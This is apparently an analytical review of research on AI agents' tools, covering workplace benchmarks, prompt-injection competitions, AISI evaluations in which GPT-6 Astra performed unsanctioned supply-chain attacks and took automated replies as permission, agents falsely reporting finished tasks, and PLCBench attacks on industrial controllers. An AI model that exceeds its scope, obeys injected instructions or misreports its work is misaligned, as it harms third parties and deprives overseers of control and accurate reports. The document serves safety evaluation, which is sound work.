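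A fourth condition used Browser-Use, a separate framework that gives the agent more information about the page's code and lets it take up to four actions per turn. Every model got its highest overall score with Browser-Use, partly because it allowed up to 80 actions, compared with 20 in the other conditions. But on drag-and-drop tasks the average score was only 29.7%, compared with 57.4% with pixels and 72.1% with page structure. Browser-Use acts on a page's underlying elements, and its commands could not reproduce the dragging motion that a plain mouse provides.

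The harness can have as large an effect as any of these. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses on the same day, using ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that works the same for every provider, and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize uses the lower score for comparisons with other companies' models. A reader who saw only one of the scores could easily misjudge what Astra can do.

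### Do stronger models depend less on the interface?

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compares agents that operate software through a screen with agents that operate it through a text API. Both used the same Gemini Flash model and had the same underlying operations. Aggarwal and Welleck built the software for four tasks, including finding a destination in a 3D scene and marking objects in a video. The scores were close on all four. Agents using the screen scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher on two tasks, and agents using the API scored 4.0 and 1.2 points higher on the other two.

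The comparison used only a subset of each competition's tasks, so differences this small may be noise. Its advantage over the tests of MCP tools is that both interfaces offered the same operations. The large gaps that Yan and colleagues and Bechard and colleagues measured came partly from operations that one interface lacked. When both interfaces offer the same operations, a capable model may do about as well with either.

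Bechard and colleagues found a larger gap between tools when they repeated their test with two smaller open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Gemma 4 31B completed 46.1% of the tasks with a terminal and 25.0% with a browser, and Qwen 3.6 27B completed 54.5% and 34.8%. The gap was about 20 points for each, compared with about one point for three of the larger models and nearly nine for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *ComponentBench*, too, the models that lost the most when working from pixels were not the strongest ones.

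Agents have become much better at using the same kind of screen control. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, the best agent in the original study of OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, succeeded on less than 12.2%, while people succeeded on 72.4%. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 86.3 out of 100 for Claude Opus 5 on a revised version of the benchmark. The revision makes the scores only roughly comparable, but the improvement is still clear.

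By contrast, the gap between a terminal and a narrow set of MCP tools is wider for larger models. In the tests by Bechard and colleagues, it was about 23 points for each of the smaller models and 35 to 40 for the larger ones. Ready-made tools help a weak model by sparing it the work of finding the right API request. A strong model can do that work itself, so a missing tool or input hurts it more. Better models thus seem to cope with awkward interfaces but lose more when an operation is missing. This conclusion rests on few models, and the smaller ones differ from the larger ones in training as well as size.

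A command line isn't always the better choice, even for a strong model. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) compared agents on 440 tasks with identical starting conditions and checks. GPT-5.4, working through the screen, did substantially better than the coding agent Codex, which ran the stronger GPT-5.5 and used a command line with skills. The paper suggests that menus and visible controls guide an agent through the right sequence of steps, particularly in audio, presentation and communication software. The agents differed in both model and interface, so the comparison can't show how much the interface contributed. It does suggest that the terminal's good results on business platforms depend on those platforms' thorough APIs.

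### When more access helps and when it hurts

If browsers and terminals suit different tasks, an agent with both should do better than an agent with only one. On ServiceNow, Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 tasks with a terminal that it failed with a browser, and 51 with a browser that it failed with a terminal. Someone who always picked the right agent for each task would have completed 89.1% of them. Some of these differences may be luck, since a second run with the same tools would also have solved a few different tasks, but others result from the tools themselves. On tasks that required an administrator to act as another user, the browser agents succeeded 95% of the time and the terminal agents never did, because the change of identity depended on cookies held in the browser.

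With both a browser and a terminal, Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1% of the ServiceNow tasks, slightly less than with either one alone, at four times the cost of the terminal alone. Its instructions were to prefer the terminal for work on data, but 82% of its tool calls went to the browser. When it had to filter a list, it often spent 30 to 50 calls clicking through menus to build a filter that the terminal agent could write in a few requests. Opus 4.6 chose between the tools better and reached 83.0% on ServiceNow with both, compared with 79.1% with a terminal and 77.6% with a browser. Across all three platforms, its lead over the browser agent was only 1.5 points, about one standard error.

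Yu and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 27B on tasks that combine screen actions with shell commands, and found far larger gains from having both kinds of access. On WeaveBench, a benchmark for such tasks, the trained model scored 43.9 with both, 11.5 with the command line alone and 6.6 with the screen alone. On Agents' Last Exam, a harder benchmark, it scored 25.0 with both and 5.9 with the screen alone.

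These figures probably exaggerate what hybrid access would add elsewhere, because both benchmarks assume that the agent has both interfaces, and removing one puts the model in a situation its training didn't prepare it for. They do show directly that the trained model's performance depended on both its training and its tools. The original Qwen model scored 13.5 on WeaveBench with both interfaces, 30 points below the trained model with the same access. Taking the screen away from the trained model lowered its score by 32 points.

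Extra information can also hurt performance. Bechard and colleagues gave the terminal agents a searchable copy of each platform's official documentation. ServiceNow's documentation had about 61,000 pages, written mainly for people using the web interface. With it, Sonnet 4.6's success rate on ServiceNow fell from 73.6% to 67.3%, while its average number of tool calls rose from 10.5 to 18. The agent spent much of its effort reading and sometimes adopted needlessly complicated methods. ERPNext's documentation describes one type of record per page, with its fields and how to create it, and the success rate there rose from 67.6% to 72.3%. Overall, Opus 4.6 performed about the same with and without documentation.

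A long list of tools could do similar harm, but the evidence for this in *MCPWorld* is weaker than its text implies. *MCPWorld* reports that adding MCP tools lowered the success rate on tasks of five to ten steps, and suggests long tool descriptions as the cause, but in its own figures the rate on those tasks rose from 72.29% to 74.70%. The harm is clearer in cases where the agent used the extra resource badly, as Sonnet 4.6 did with the browser and the ServiceNow manuals.

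### Tools that agents make for themselves

An agent with a terminal can also save what it learns. Bechard and colleagues let Sonnet 4.6 keep a folder of "skills", meaning scripts and notes it wrote during one task and could consult in later ones. Its overall success rate rose from 72.7% to 76.1%, and its average cost per task fell from $0.56 to $0.38.

The benefit varied with the model's prior knowledge of the platform. On ERPNext, the least common of the three, the agent wrote 25 skill files and its success rate rose by 5.3 points. On GitLab it wrote two and gained 1.6 points, with slightly higher costs. On ServiceNow it gained 3.4 points and its costs fell by 44%, mostly because it no longer had to rediscover how the API worked.

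Most of the files held recipes for creating or changing records. The recipe was usually a single API call, and the rest of the file covered what could go wrong. According to one file, turning on the ERPNext setting "so_required" allowed invoices without sales orders, the reverse of what its name implies. Several included a reliable way to format requests so the shell parsed them correctly.

The agent became better at finding the sequence of calls it needed, but the outcomes it could reach stayed the same, since it could have sent the same requests from the start. An evaluation that starts every task with an empty folder would therefore underestimate an agent that has been working on the same system for a month.

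The size of the gain is uncertain. Bechard and colleagues ran one model through each platform once, in a fixed order, and a skill helps more if the agent learns it early. If the two overall success rates came from independent samples, the difference of 3.4 points would be only about one and a half standard errors. The saving on ServiceNow is large enough that it is less likely to be due to chance. Saved skills can also carry a mistake or a malicious instruction from one task into later ones, so Bechard and colleagues recommend treating the files as untrusted input.

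### From test scores to live systems

The programs that grade these tasks usually check whether the requested change exists at the end, but not what else the agent did. One agent created two problem records when the task asked for one, and still passed. Bechard and colleagues looked for such side effects by reviewing every request that could change a record. On tasks that asked only for information, the terminal agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 cases and the MCP agents in 2 of 466. When asked to read the access token for a GitLab news feed, three of the four models tried to replace it, which on a live system could cut off anything still using the old token.

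Such errors were rare, but the review recorded only the agents' requests and the platforms' responses, not the state in which the agents left the records. It also couldn't cover the browser agents, because a click that submits a form looks the same in the log as a click that opens a menu. The side effects of browser access, the kind most like ordinary office work, therefore remain unmeasured.

An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently an agent handles each type of task. Each type of ServiceNow task came in ten versions with different names, dates and values. With a terminal, Opus 4.6 succeeded on about 79% of individual tasks but completed all ten versions of only 40.6% of the task types, and Sonnet 4.6 completed all ten versions of 9.1%. With MCP tools, no model completed all ten versions of any type. Consistency matters to a business that wants to automate a routine job,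 because an agent that fails one time in five still needs someone to check its work. The terminal agents were most consistent at ordering from a catalog and filling in forms, and least consistent at reading or calculating values that the platform displays on screen.

The tests were also easier for the agents than most workplaces would be. Each task used one platform in one session, and the researchers reset the platform before the next task. Nobody planted misleading instructions in the material the agents read. An unwanted change affected one record in the tests, but in a live system it could trigger automatic rules that alter other records, send notices or start an approval process.

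## Tests of harmful behaviour when agents are given powerful tools

Safety tests cover the dangers that the workplace tests left out. Researchers give agents tools that can do damage, put the agents in situations where they could misuse those tools, and count how often they do.

Harm in such a test takes three steps. The agent has to reach a point where it could do harm, attempt the harmful action, and complete it:

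*P*(harm) = *P*(reach) × *P*(attempt, once there) × *P*(complete, once attempted).

Removing a tool or a permission can reduce one of these three probabilities to zero, which makes their product zero. When all three are above zero, their sizes also depend on the model and the setting. Published rates often cover only part of the product, so an agent with a rate of 50% in one test could be as dangerous as an agent with a rate of 30% in another.

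### Harm during ordinary office work

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave every agent the same five tools: a file system, a shell, a Python interpreter, a web browser and a messaging tool. These were working tools, but they ran inside a sealed container with local copies of websites for sharing files, developing software and tracking issues. A language model played the colleagues and customers the agent could message. The 356 tasks covered risks such as leaked keys, deleted files, privacy breaches and embezzlement.

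The harm in these tasks came from three sources. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmless and the agent had to notice a danger on its own, such as a script that would delete files. In others, the user meant well but a colleague or customer tried to manipulate the agent. In the rest, the user's request was malicious. A program checked the final state of the files and websites for damage, and a second model, GPT-4.1, read each run and judged whether the agent had acted unsafely, even in runs it failed to finish.

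The table shows the results for the seven models. The third column of figures is the product of the first two.

| Model | Reached the dangerous point | Acted unsafely, of those runs | Acted unsafely, of all runs | Left damage, of runs that reached the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.3% | 49.1% | 29.6% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 59.7% | 51.2% | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 | 65.2% | 52.6% | 34.3% | 52.2% |
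| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.7% | 62.2% | 33.4% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.1% | 62.8% | 32.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.0% | 65.8% | 36.2% | 32.6% |
| o3-mini | 56.7% | 72.7% | 41.2% | 32.3% |

The unsafe behaviour rates of 49% to 73% count only runs that reached the dangerous point. Many runs ended earlier because the agent got lost on a website, couldn't log in or used a tool incorrectly. GPT-5 acted unsafely less often than DeepSeek-R1 once it reached that point, but it reached it more often, so it acted unsafely in a slightly larger share of all runs. A more capable model can therefore do more harm with the same tools even if it is somewhat more cautious.

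The last column seems to support this, since the two newest models left damage about half the time and the other five about a third of the time. However, the scoring may have differed for the two newest models. The five older models all fall within 0.6 points of one another, and the paper refers in one place to five models instead of seven.

The judge, GPT-4.1, also missed many unsafe runs. In a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, it rated 35.9% unsafe, while two experts rated 71.7% unsafe. It often overlooked agents that never agreed to an unsafe request in words but made the tool calls anyway. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their unsafe rates as lower bounds.

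For some models, the rate of unsafe behaviour varied more with the source of the harm than it did between models overall. Claude Sonnet 3.7 acted unsafely in 85.7% of tasks with a harmless request and in 30% of tasks with a malicious one. It had apparently learned to refuse malicious requests, but this did little to prevent harm when the request was harmless. In one task, GPT-4o wrote a secret API key directly into a program's code because that was the quickest way to get the program working. In another, several models made a private code repository public because a fired employee asked them to.

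Unsafe rates were highest on tasks that needed the browser, at 59% to 75% depending on the model, compared with 45% to 70% on tasks that used messaging. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that long web pages fill the model's context and distract it from warning signs. Their results can't confirm this, because every agent had all five tools and the browser tasks differed from the others. A direct test would give an agent the same confidential file once on a website and once already in its folder.

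Pressure to finish a job can also make an agent more likely to choose a harmful tool. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests this with 5,874 tasks in cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading itself). It applies six kinds of pressure at graded intensities and scores how readily each model chooses a harmful tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% under pressure. Models that rarely chose harmful tools without pressure chose them much more often under it, and models' statements about safety policies poorly predicted which tools they used.

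This score measures whether the agent attempts harm, not whether it could succeed. It is useful for comparing models or levels of pressure, but a model that picks a dangerous tool 79% of the time in a test built around that choice may almost never face the choice in ordinary work.

### Instructions from outsiders

The largest tests of prompt injection have been public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Attackers could address the agent directly or use indirect injection, which puts the instructions in third-party material that the agent reads. The table gives the average success rate for each route, calculated on a different base from the 3.4% overall rate.

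| What the attacker got the agent to do | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct attacks overall, and almost nine times as often when the aim was a prohibited action. An agent is exposed to indirect attacks only if it can take in outside material, so this is some of the best available evidence that a tool for reading can make an agent's other tools more dangerous. However, the comparison isn't controlled. The direct total includes a category of violation that had no indirect attacks, and the scenarios for the two types of attack may have differed in difficulty.

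A low success rate per attempt gave little protection against repeated attempts. On a selected subset of the attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten tries. Repetition alone would produce roughly this result, since ten independent tries with a 27.1% chance each would succeed at least once about 96% of the time (1 − 0.729¹⁰). The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition, so attackers did not need to tailor them to each model.

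*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition that focused on indirect attacks and covered 13 models and 37 target behaviors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies sponsored it. Two design choices affect what its success rates mean. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, so submitted attacks already looked promising. The organizers also turned off extended reasoning for most models to make the comparison fair, although many people use these models with reasoning on.

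Newer models may resist injection better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is significantly more robust to injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But this result comes from OpenAI's own tests, and attackers in a competition have more time and more reason to look for inputs those tests missed.

Competitions also give each attacker a defined target. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a looser experiment, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents had email accounts, Discord access, file systems, a shell and memory that persisted between conversations. They had everything needed for the leak in the three-tool example, as well as a general-purpose tool, the shell. Some of the researchers behaved like ordinary users and others tried to cause trouble.

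The study documents eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used up computing resources without limit. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed it had not, so a user relying on the agent's report would not have known anything was wrong.

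The eleven cases show that these agents could cause such failures with common tools, in a working environment where people could improvise. They don't show how often such failures occur, because the researchers looked for failures and selected representative ones. The study doesn't compare these agents with others that lacked a shell or an email account, so it's unknown how many of the failures depended on each tool.

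### The same goal with different actions

None of the tests above repeated the same tasks with a tool removed. The closest equivalent comes from research on automated security testing, where organizations attack their own networks to find weaknesses.

*Incalmo* (2025) presents a system in which a language model plans high-level tasks and specialized software agents carry them out. The researchers compared it with other LLM-based tools on a benchmark of 40 simulated networks, each with several computers. They found that being able to use high-level tasks mattered more than model size. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, succeeded in most of the networks when it could use them.

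High-level actions don't necessarily let an agent with a shell achieve anything new, but they make it far more likely to find a sequence of steps that works. If a weak model fails with raw commands, people assessing danger therefore learn little about what it could do with better tools. But the specialized agents in the experiment provide expertise that the small model lacks, as well as a different interface, so part of the success is due to the people who built them.

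More recent models can supply some of that expertise themselves. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI built without planting a way to break in. The agents started on a computer with network access but no credentials for the company's accounts, and had to gain administrative control of its research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra models also built or repaired their own tools.

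The choice of model made little difference when agents had ready-made actions, but it decided the outcome when they were given a plain starting machine. The two studies used different networks and models from different generations, but their results fit the pattern from the workplace tests, in which ready-made tools helped weaker models most.

The Zero Energy result also depended on the test conditions. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attack, and a configuration error gave the agents an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organization. But AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the agents' results.

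### The same tools with different models

Before Zero Energy, which tested whether agents could do what they were told, AISI had tested whether they would do something nobody had requested. In several incidents in 2026, agents in cybersecurity evaluations had gone beyond their assigned targets and acted against outside systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate that situation safely.

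AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate an entire scenario. When the agent issued a command, a model wrote the response, and nothing happened outside the simulation. The agent was instructed to complete a cyber evaluation. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the agent received a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the obvious approaches were already exhausted when it began. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

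A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software that others supply to it. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs in an evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. These attacks were outside the scope of the evaluation.

All three models had the same opportunity, so the tools can't explain the difference between them. But the tools made a rate above zero possible, since an agent confined to a real network with no outside connection could not have completed the same attack, whatever its inclinations. Both points fit Stein's account of tools and tendencies.

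The rates of completed attacks, 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, depend on both a model's willingness to try and its ability to finish. Zero Energy shows that Astra is much more skilled than Sol at this kind of work, so some of Sol's lower rate could reflect failed attempts. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models.

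Models other than Astra also went out of bounds. In a separate analysis in July 2026, AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. That rate counts attempts at any kind of cheating, on tasks different from the simulation, so it isn't comparable with Sol's 6.3% there.

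The simulation's setup also affected the result. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra's 29.2% rate comes from a setting where nobody refused. A supervisor who answered "no" might have lowered that rate considerably without affecting a model that didn't ask.

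AISI also tried clearer instructions, which restricted the agent to the local systems named in its task. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. The new wording left Astra able to take the same actions as before, whereas blocking a connection removes some of them.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. The security vendor Socket quotes OpenAI, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, as finding that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

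Both results could be accurate. OpenAI has a commercial interest in presenting its new model as safer, but AISI built its scenario from earlier incidents, which made a failure more likely. A model can improve in most situations and get worse in a few. An average over one set of situations won't predict its behavior in another, so neither 0% nor 29.2% is Astra's general rate of exceeding its authority.

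### Can simulated tools predict real behavior?

A simulated tool can make harm look easier than it is. If an agent tries to open an account on an invented website, the model simulating the site may let it, whereas a real site might require a working email address or block the attempt. The working tools in *OpenAgentSafety* stopped more than a third of runs before they reached the dangerous point. A simulation removes many of these obstacles, so it is better evidence of what an agent would attempt than of the damage it would succeed in doing.

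Tests can also understate what an agent could do. Evaluators usually cap the computing an agent may use on a task, and in 2026 AISI reported that raising the caps changes both measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. A simulated environment contains only what its designers, or the model running it, put in it, so it may lack things found on a real office computer, such as a forgotten password file or an undocumented connection.

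The harder problem is that a model may recognize the test. It might then behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it concludes that nobody can be hurt. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September simulation. It is unknown whether the effect makes the measured rates too high or too low, and it may differ between models, which would also distort the comparison between Astra and Sol.

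Using functioning tools doesn't fully solve this. In another AISI experiment, an open-source agent called OpenClaw ran in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn this much about its surroundings can probably often tell that it is being tested.

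In a technical paper on a July 2026 incident, quoted by Willison, AISI counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 evaluation attempts. Agents therefore sometimes exceed their scope when their tools are real. AISI is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people, and OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. An agent whose tools reach beyond a test can do real damage if it mistakes a real website for part of the exercise.

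## Tests on physical processes

In the workplace tests, an agent had usually finished the job once the receiving system accepted its request. When a calendar service accepts a new time, for example, the appointment has moved. In an industrial plant, the result of an accepted request also depends on a controller and the physics of the process. An agent can change a value in a boiler's controller without changing the pressure.

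### From network access to a physical effect

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents get from one to the other. It connected four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers to computer simulations of four processes: a single tank, a heater, a heated tank in which level and temperature affect each other, and four linked tanks. The PLCs ran their control programs as they would in a plant, but the simulation supplied their sensor readings and acted on their commands, a setup called hardware-in-the-loop.

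Each agent started with network access to one PLC, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping the tank more than 85% full. It had a shell, Python, a file system, public software libraries for communicating with industrial equipment, and tools that showed part of the state of the process. It had no information about how the PLC communicated, where it stored its values or how its control program worked. Each run was limited to one hour and 100 actions. Five models attempted each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

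Before testing any agent, Zhou and colleagues left each combination alone for an hour to check that the process stayed normal. They then ran a script with full information about the setup to check that the harmful goal was achievable. These checks make it unlikely that a faulty setup caused either the agents' failures or their successes.

| Stage | What the agent had to do | Runs that got there (of 240) |
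|---|---|---|
| Discover | Identify the service through which the PLC communicates | 191 |
| Read | Get valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Write | Get the PLC to accept a new value | 141 |
| Manipulate | Change a value that the running process uses | 137 |
| Disrupt | Hold the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Impact | Hold the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agents reached the last stage in 75 of 240 runs (31.3%). In 98 runs, the agent never got a valid reading, and in 62 it changed a process-linked value but did not sustain the effect. In the other five, it got a valid reading but did not change a process-linked value.

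These counts are more reliable than those in tests that use a language model as judge, such as *OpenAgentSafety*, because a program assigned the stages by fixed rules. It used network records and the simulation's log, not the agent's claims about what it had done.

The agent could read from the PLC in 142 runs, and in 141 of those it also wrote to the PLC successfully. Zhou and colleagues had deliberately left these controllers writable, so the result doesn't show how many controllers in real plants are writable.

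### Same tools, different models

GPT 5.5 caused a sustained effect in 38 of its 48 runs (79.2%). Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5 (10.4%). All five had the same tools, instructions and limits. The best and worst models were 69 points apart, whereas on business software, changing the model moved the terminal agent's score by at most 6 points.

One likely reason is that the business platforms had thorough APIs, while the agents in *PLCBench* had to work out from the responses of unfamiliar equipment how it behaved. The five models may also have been less evenly matched. Either way, the finding that tools matter more than models does not hold in every setting.

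Much of the difference arose at the first barrier. Agents got a valid reading from two of the PLCs in 118 of 120 runs, but from the other two in only 24 of 120, and all 24 of those runs used GPT 5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Zhou and colleagues counted explicit refusals as failures, so a low score could partly reflect a model's unwillingness. On one of the two difficult PLCs, however, 40 of the 48 runs that found the service but got no reading used all 100 actions, which suggests most of those agents were still trying.

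GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, but only 9 combinations succeeded in all three attempts. This inconsistency matters more for routine control than for an attacker who can retry.

### Why an accepted write may change nothing

Even if the boiler's PLC confirms a new value written by an agent, the control program may never use it. If the value is the current command to the fuel valve, the PLC may overwrite it with a newly calculated command in its next scan cycle. If the valve does open further, the pressure rises, the sensor detects the rise, and the control program closes the valve again. If the pressure keeps climbing, protective logic may shut off the fuel.

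The "manipulate" stage in *PLCBench* counts only values that the running process uses, which rules out the first possibility. The other obstacles remain, and their strength depends on the process.

| Simulated process | Harmful condition | Built-in protection | Sustained, of runs with a process-linked write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank | Level above 85% | Drains the tank at 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Heater | Temperature above 130°C | Stops heating and starts cooling above 135°C | 20 of 36 |
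| Heated tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | Drains the tank at high level but leaves the heater as it was | 19 of 34 |
| Four linked tanks | One upper tank above 85%, the other between 45% and 60% | Stops the pumps if either upper tank passes 95% | 11 of 33 |

The four linked tanks were the hardest process because the agent had to raise one level while holding another within a band, and the tanks' flows affect each other. In 14 of the 33 runs, the agent never disturbed the process for even five seconds. Disturbing a process evidently takes less skill than holding it in a chosen state. With the heater and the heated tank, agents disturbed the process in 65 of 70 runs but sustained the harmful condition in only 39.

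Many of these failed attempts might have succeeded with more time. All 22 failures at this point with the four tanks came when the agent reached the limit on actions or time, as did 20 of the 26 late failures with the heater and the heated tank.

The table also shows a weakness in the safeguards. Each one protects against an extreme value, but the harmful condition lies just below that value or is a combination that no single limit covers. Zhou and colleagues recommend protecting against hazardous regions, including combinations of variables, as well as extreme readings.

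Human attackers face the same gap between a command and its effect. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses security company Kaspersky's review of roughly forty attacks on industrial organizations. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the refrigeration compressors and destroyed them. Sending such commands has been easy for years, but fewer attackers know enough about refrigeration to see what the commands would do to the compressors. The developers of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, had finished the part that spreads through USB drives but not the part meant to alter the water treatment.

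*PLCBench* tests only some of this knowledge. The researchers told the agents which harmful condition to produce, and the agents had to discover how to produce it. The 31.3% success rate therefore doesn't measure whether an agent can work out what would destroy a particular machine.

### Better observation makes write access more powerful

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether agents did better when they could see more of the process. They repeated 90 runs on the two PLCs that agents could already read reliably, using every process except the single tank. This time the agents received additional physical measurements, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent readings, but no new information about how to communicate with the PLC.

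With the basic view, agents sustained the harmful condition in 38 of the 86 runs that included a process-linked write (44.2%). With the richer view, they did so in 57 of 89 such runs (64.0%). The difference is about 2.7 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. Runs that share a model and a process aren't fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

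Better feedback may explain the improvement. If an agent sees only that the temperature isn't rising, it can't tell whether it changed the wrong value or changed the right one and the controller is counteracting the change. Information about the control loop can help it distinguish these cases and choose a better next step.

An agent that can only observe deserves more attention than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score of 0 would warrant, because its observations can make another agent's write access much more effective. Zhou and colleagues suggest that permission to view detailed monitoring data should not automatically include permission to change the process.

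A company that restricts what an agent sees might make an attack harder but ordinary errors more likely, because an agent that legitimately adjusts set points needs good feedback to notice its mistakes.

A second comparison used a PLC simulated in software, with one common interface for all four processes. All 60 simulated runs reached a process-linked write, compared with 137 of 240 on the physical PLCs. Among the runs that reached a write, success rates were similar, at 50.0% on the simulated PLC and 54.7% on the physical ones. The physical PLCs' unfamiliar interfaces prevented many agents from reaching a write but offered little protection after that.

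The simulated PLC differs from the physical ones in more than its interface, so the comparison doesn't isolate the interface's effect. Still, it suggests what could happen if a company gave an agent a ready-made tool for its controllers. The tool would handle the step that the agent failed to complete in the 98 runs that ended before a valid reading. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat a difficult interface as something that slows an agent down, and advise operators to restrict who can connect to the controller.

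### What *PLCBench* left out

The simulated plants were far simpler than real ones. Each had a single controller and a few equations, with no equipment that could crack, wear out or burn. "Impact" means that a variable stayed past a chosen threshold for 30 seconds, which isn't necessarily damage. For example, a tank that is 86% full has not overflowed, and its own protection allows levels up to 90%.

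The protective logic ran inside the same PLC that the agent was attacking, and the benchmark describes no separate safety instrumented system. An agent that changed the stored sensor values could make the PLC act on false readings, whereas a separate system has its own sensors. Such a system would have made some of the goals harder to reach, but only if its limits covered the harmful condition. Zhou and colleagues recommend independent protection where the consequences justify it, but they did not test any.

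No one acted as the plant's operators during the experiment. In 40 runs, the agent held the process in an abnormal state for at least five seconds but never sustained the final goal. An alert operator might have had time to intervene in runs like these, or even in successful ones, but the experiment did not measure how long that would take.

The instructions made the agents' task easier by telling them that the test was authorized, that the goal was achievable and that they should keep trying. The results therefore measure what agents can do when directed, and provide little evidence of what they would do on their own. The rules made the task harder by barring agents from reprogramming the controller and limiting how often they could communicate with it. A real attacker might ignore both restrictions.

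### Reaching the controller in the first place

Every agent in *PLCBench* began with a connection to the PLC, but Cooling Tower, a simulated network that AISI built to test attacks on operational technology, also covers part of the route to the industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

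In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the cyber range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the range's IT sections, so its failure does not necessarily show that it is weak with industrial systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 did not complete the range either.

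A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first success by any model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) attributes the result to improvements between two versions of the same model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The test range had no active defenders, and the agent started with access to the network.

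Models released since May may do better. Anthropic lists further cyber-range testing by AISI among its evaluations of Claude Opus 5, and newer OpenAI models have since compromised Zero Energy, AISI's hardened company network. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, but an attacker may need to cross a similar office network to reach a plant. If limited IT skills held the models back on Cooling Tower, this progress matters for plants as well.

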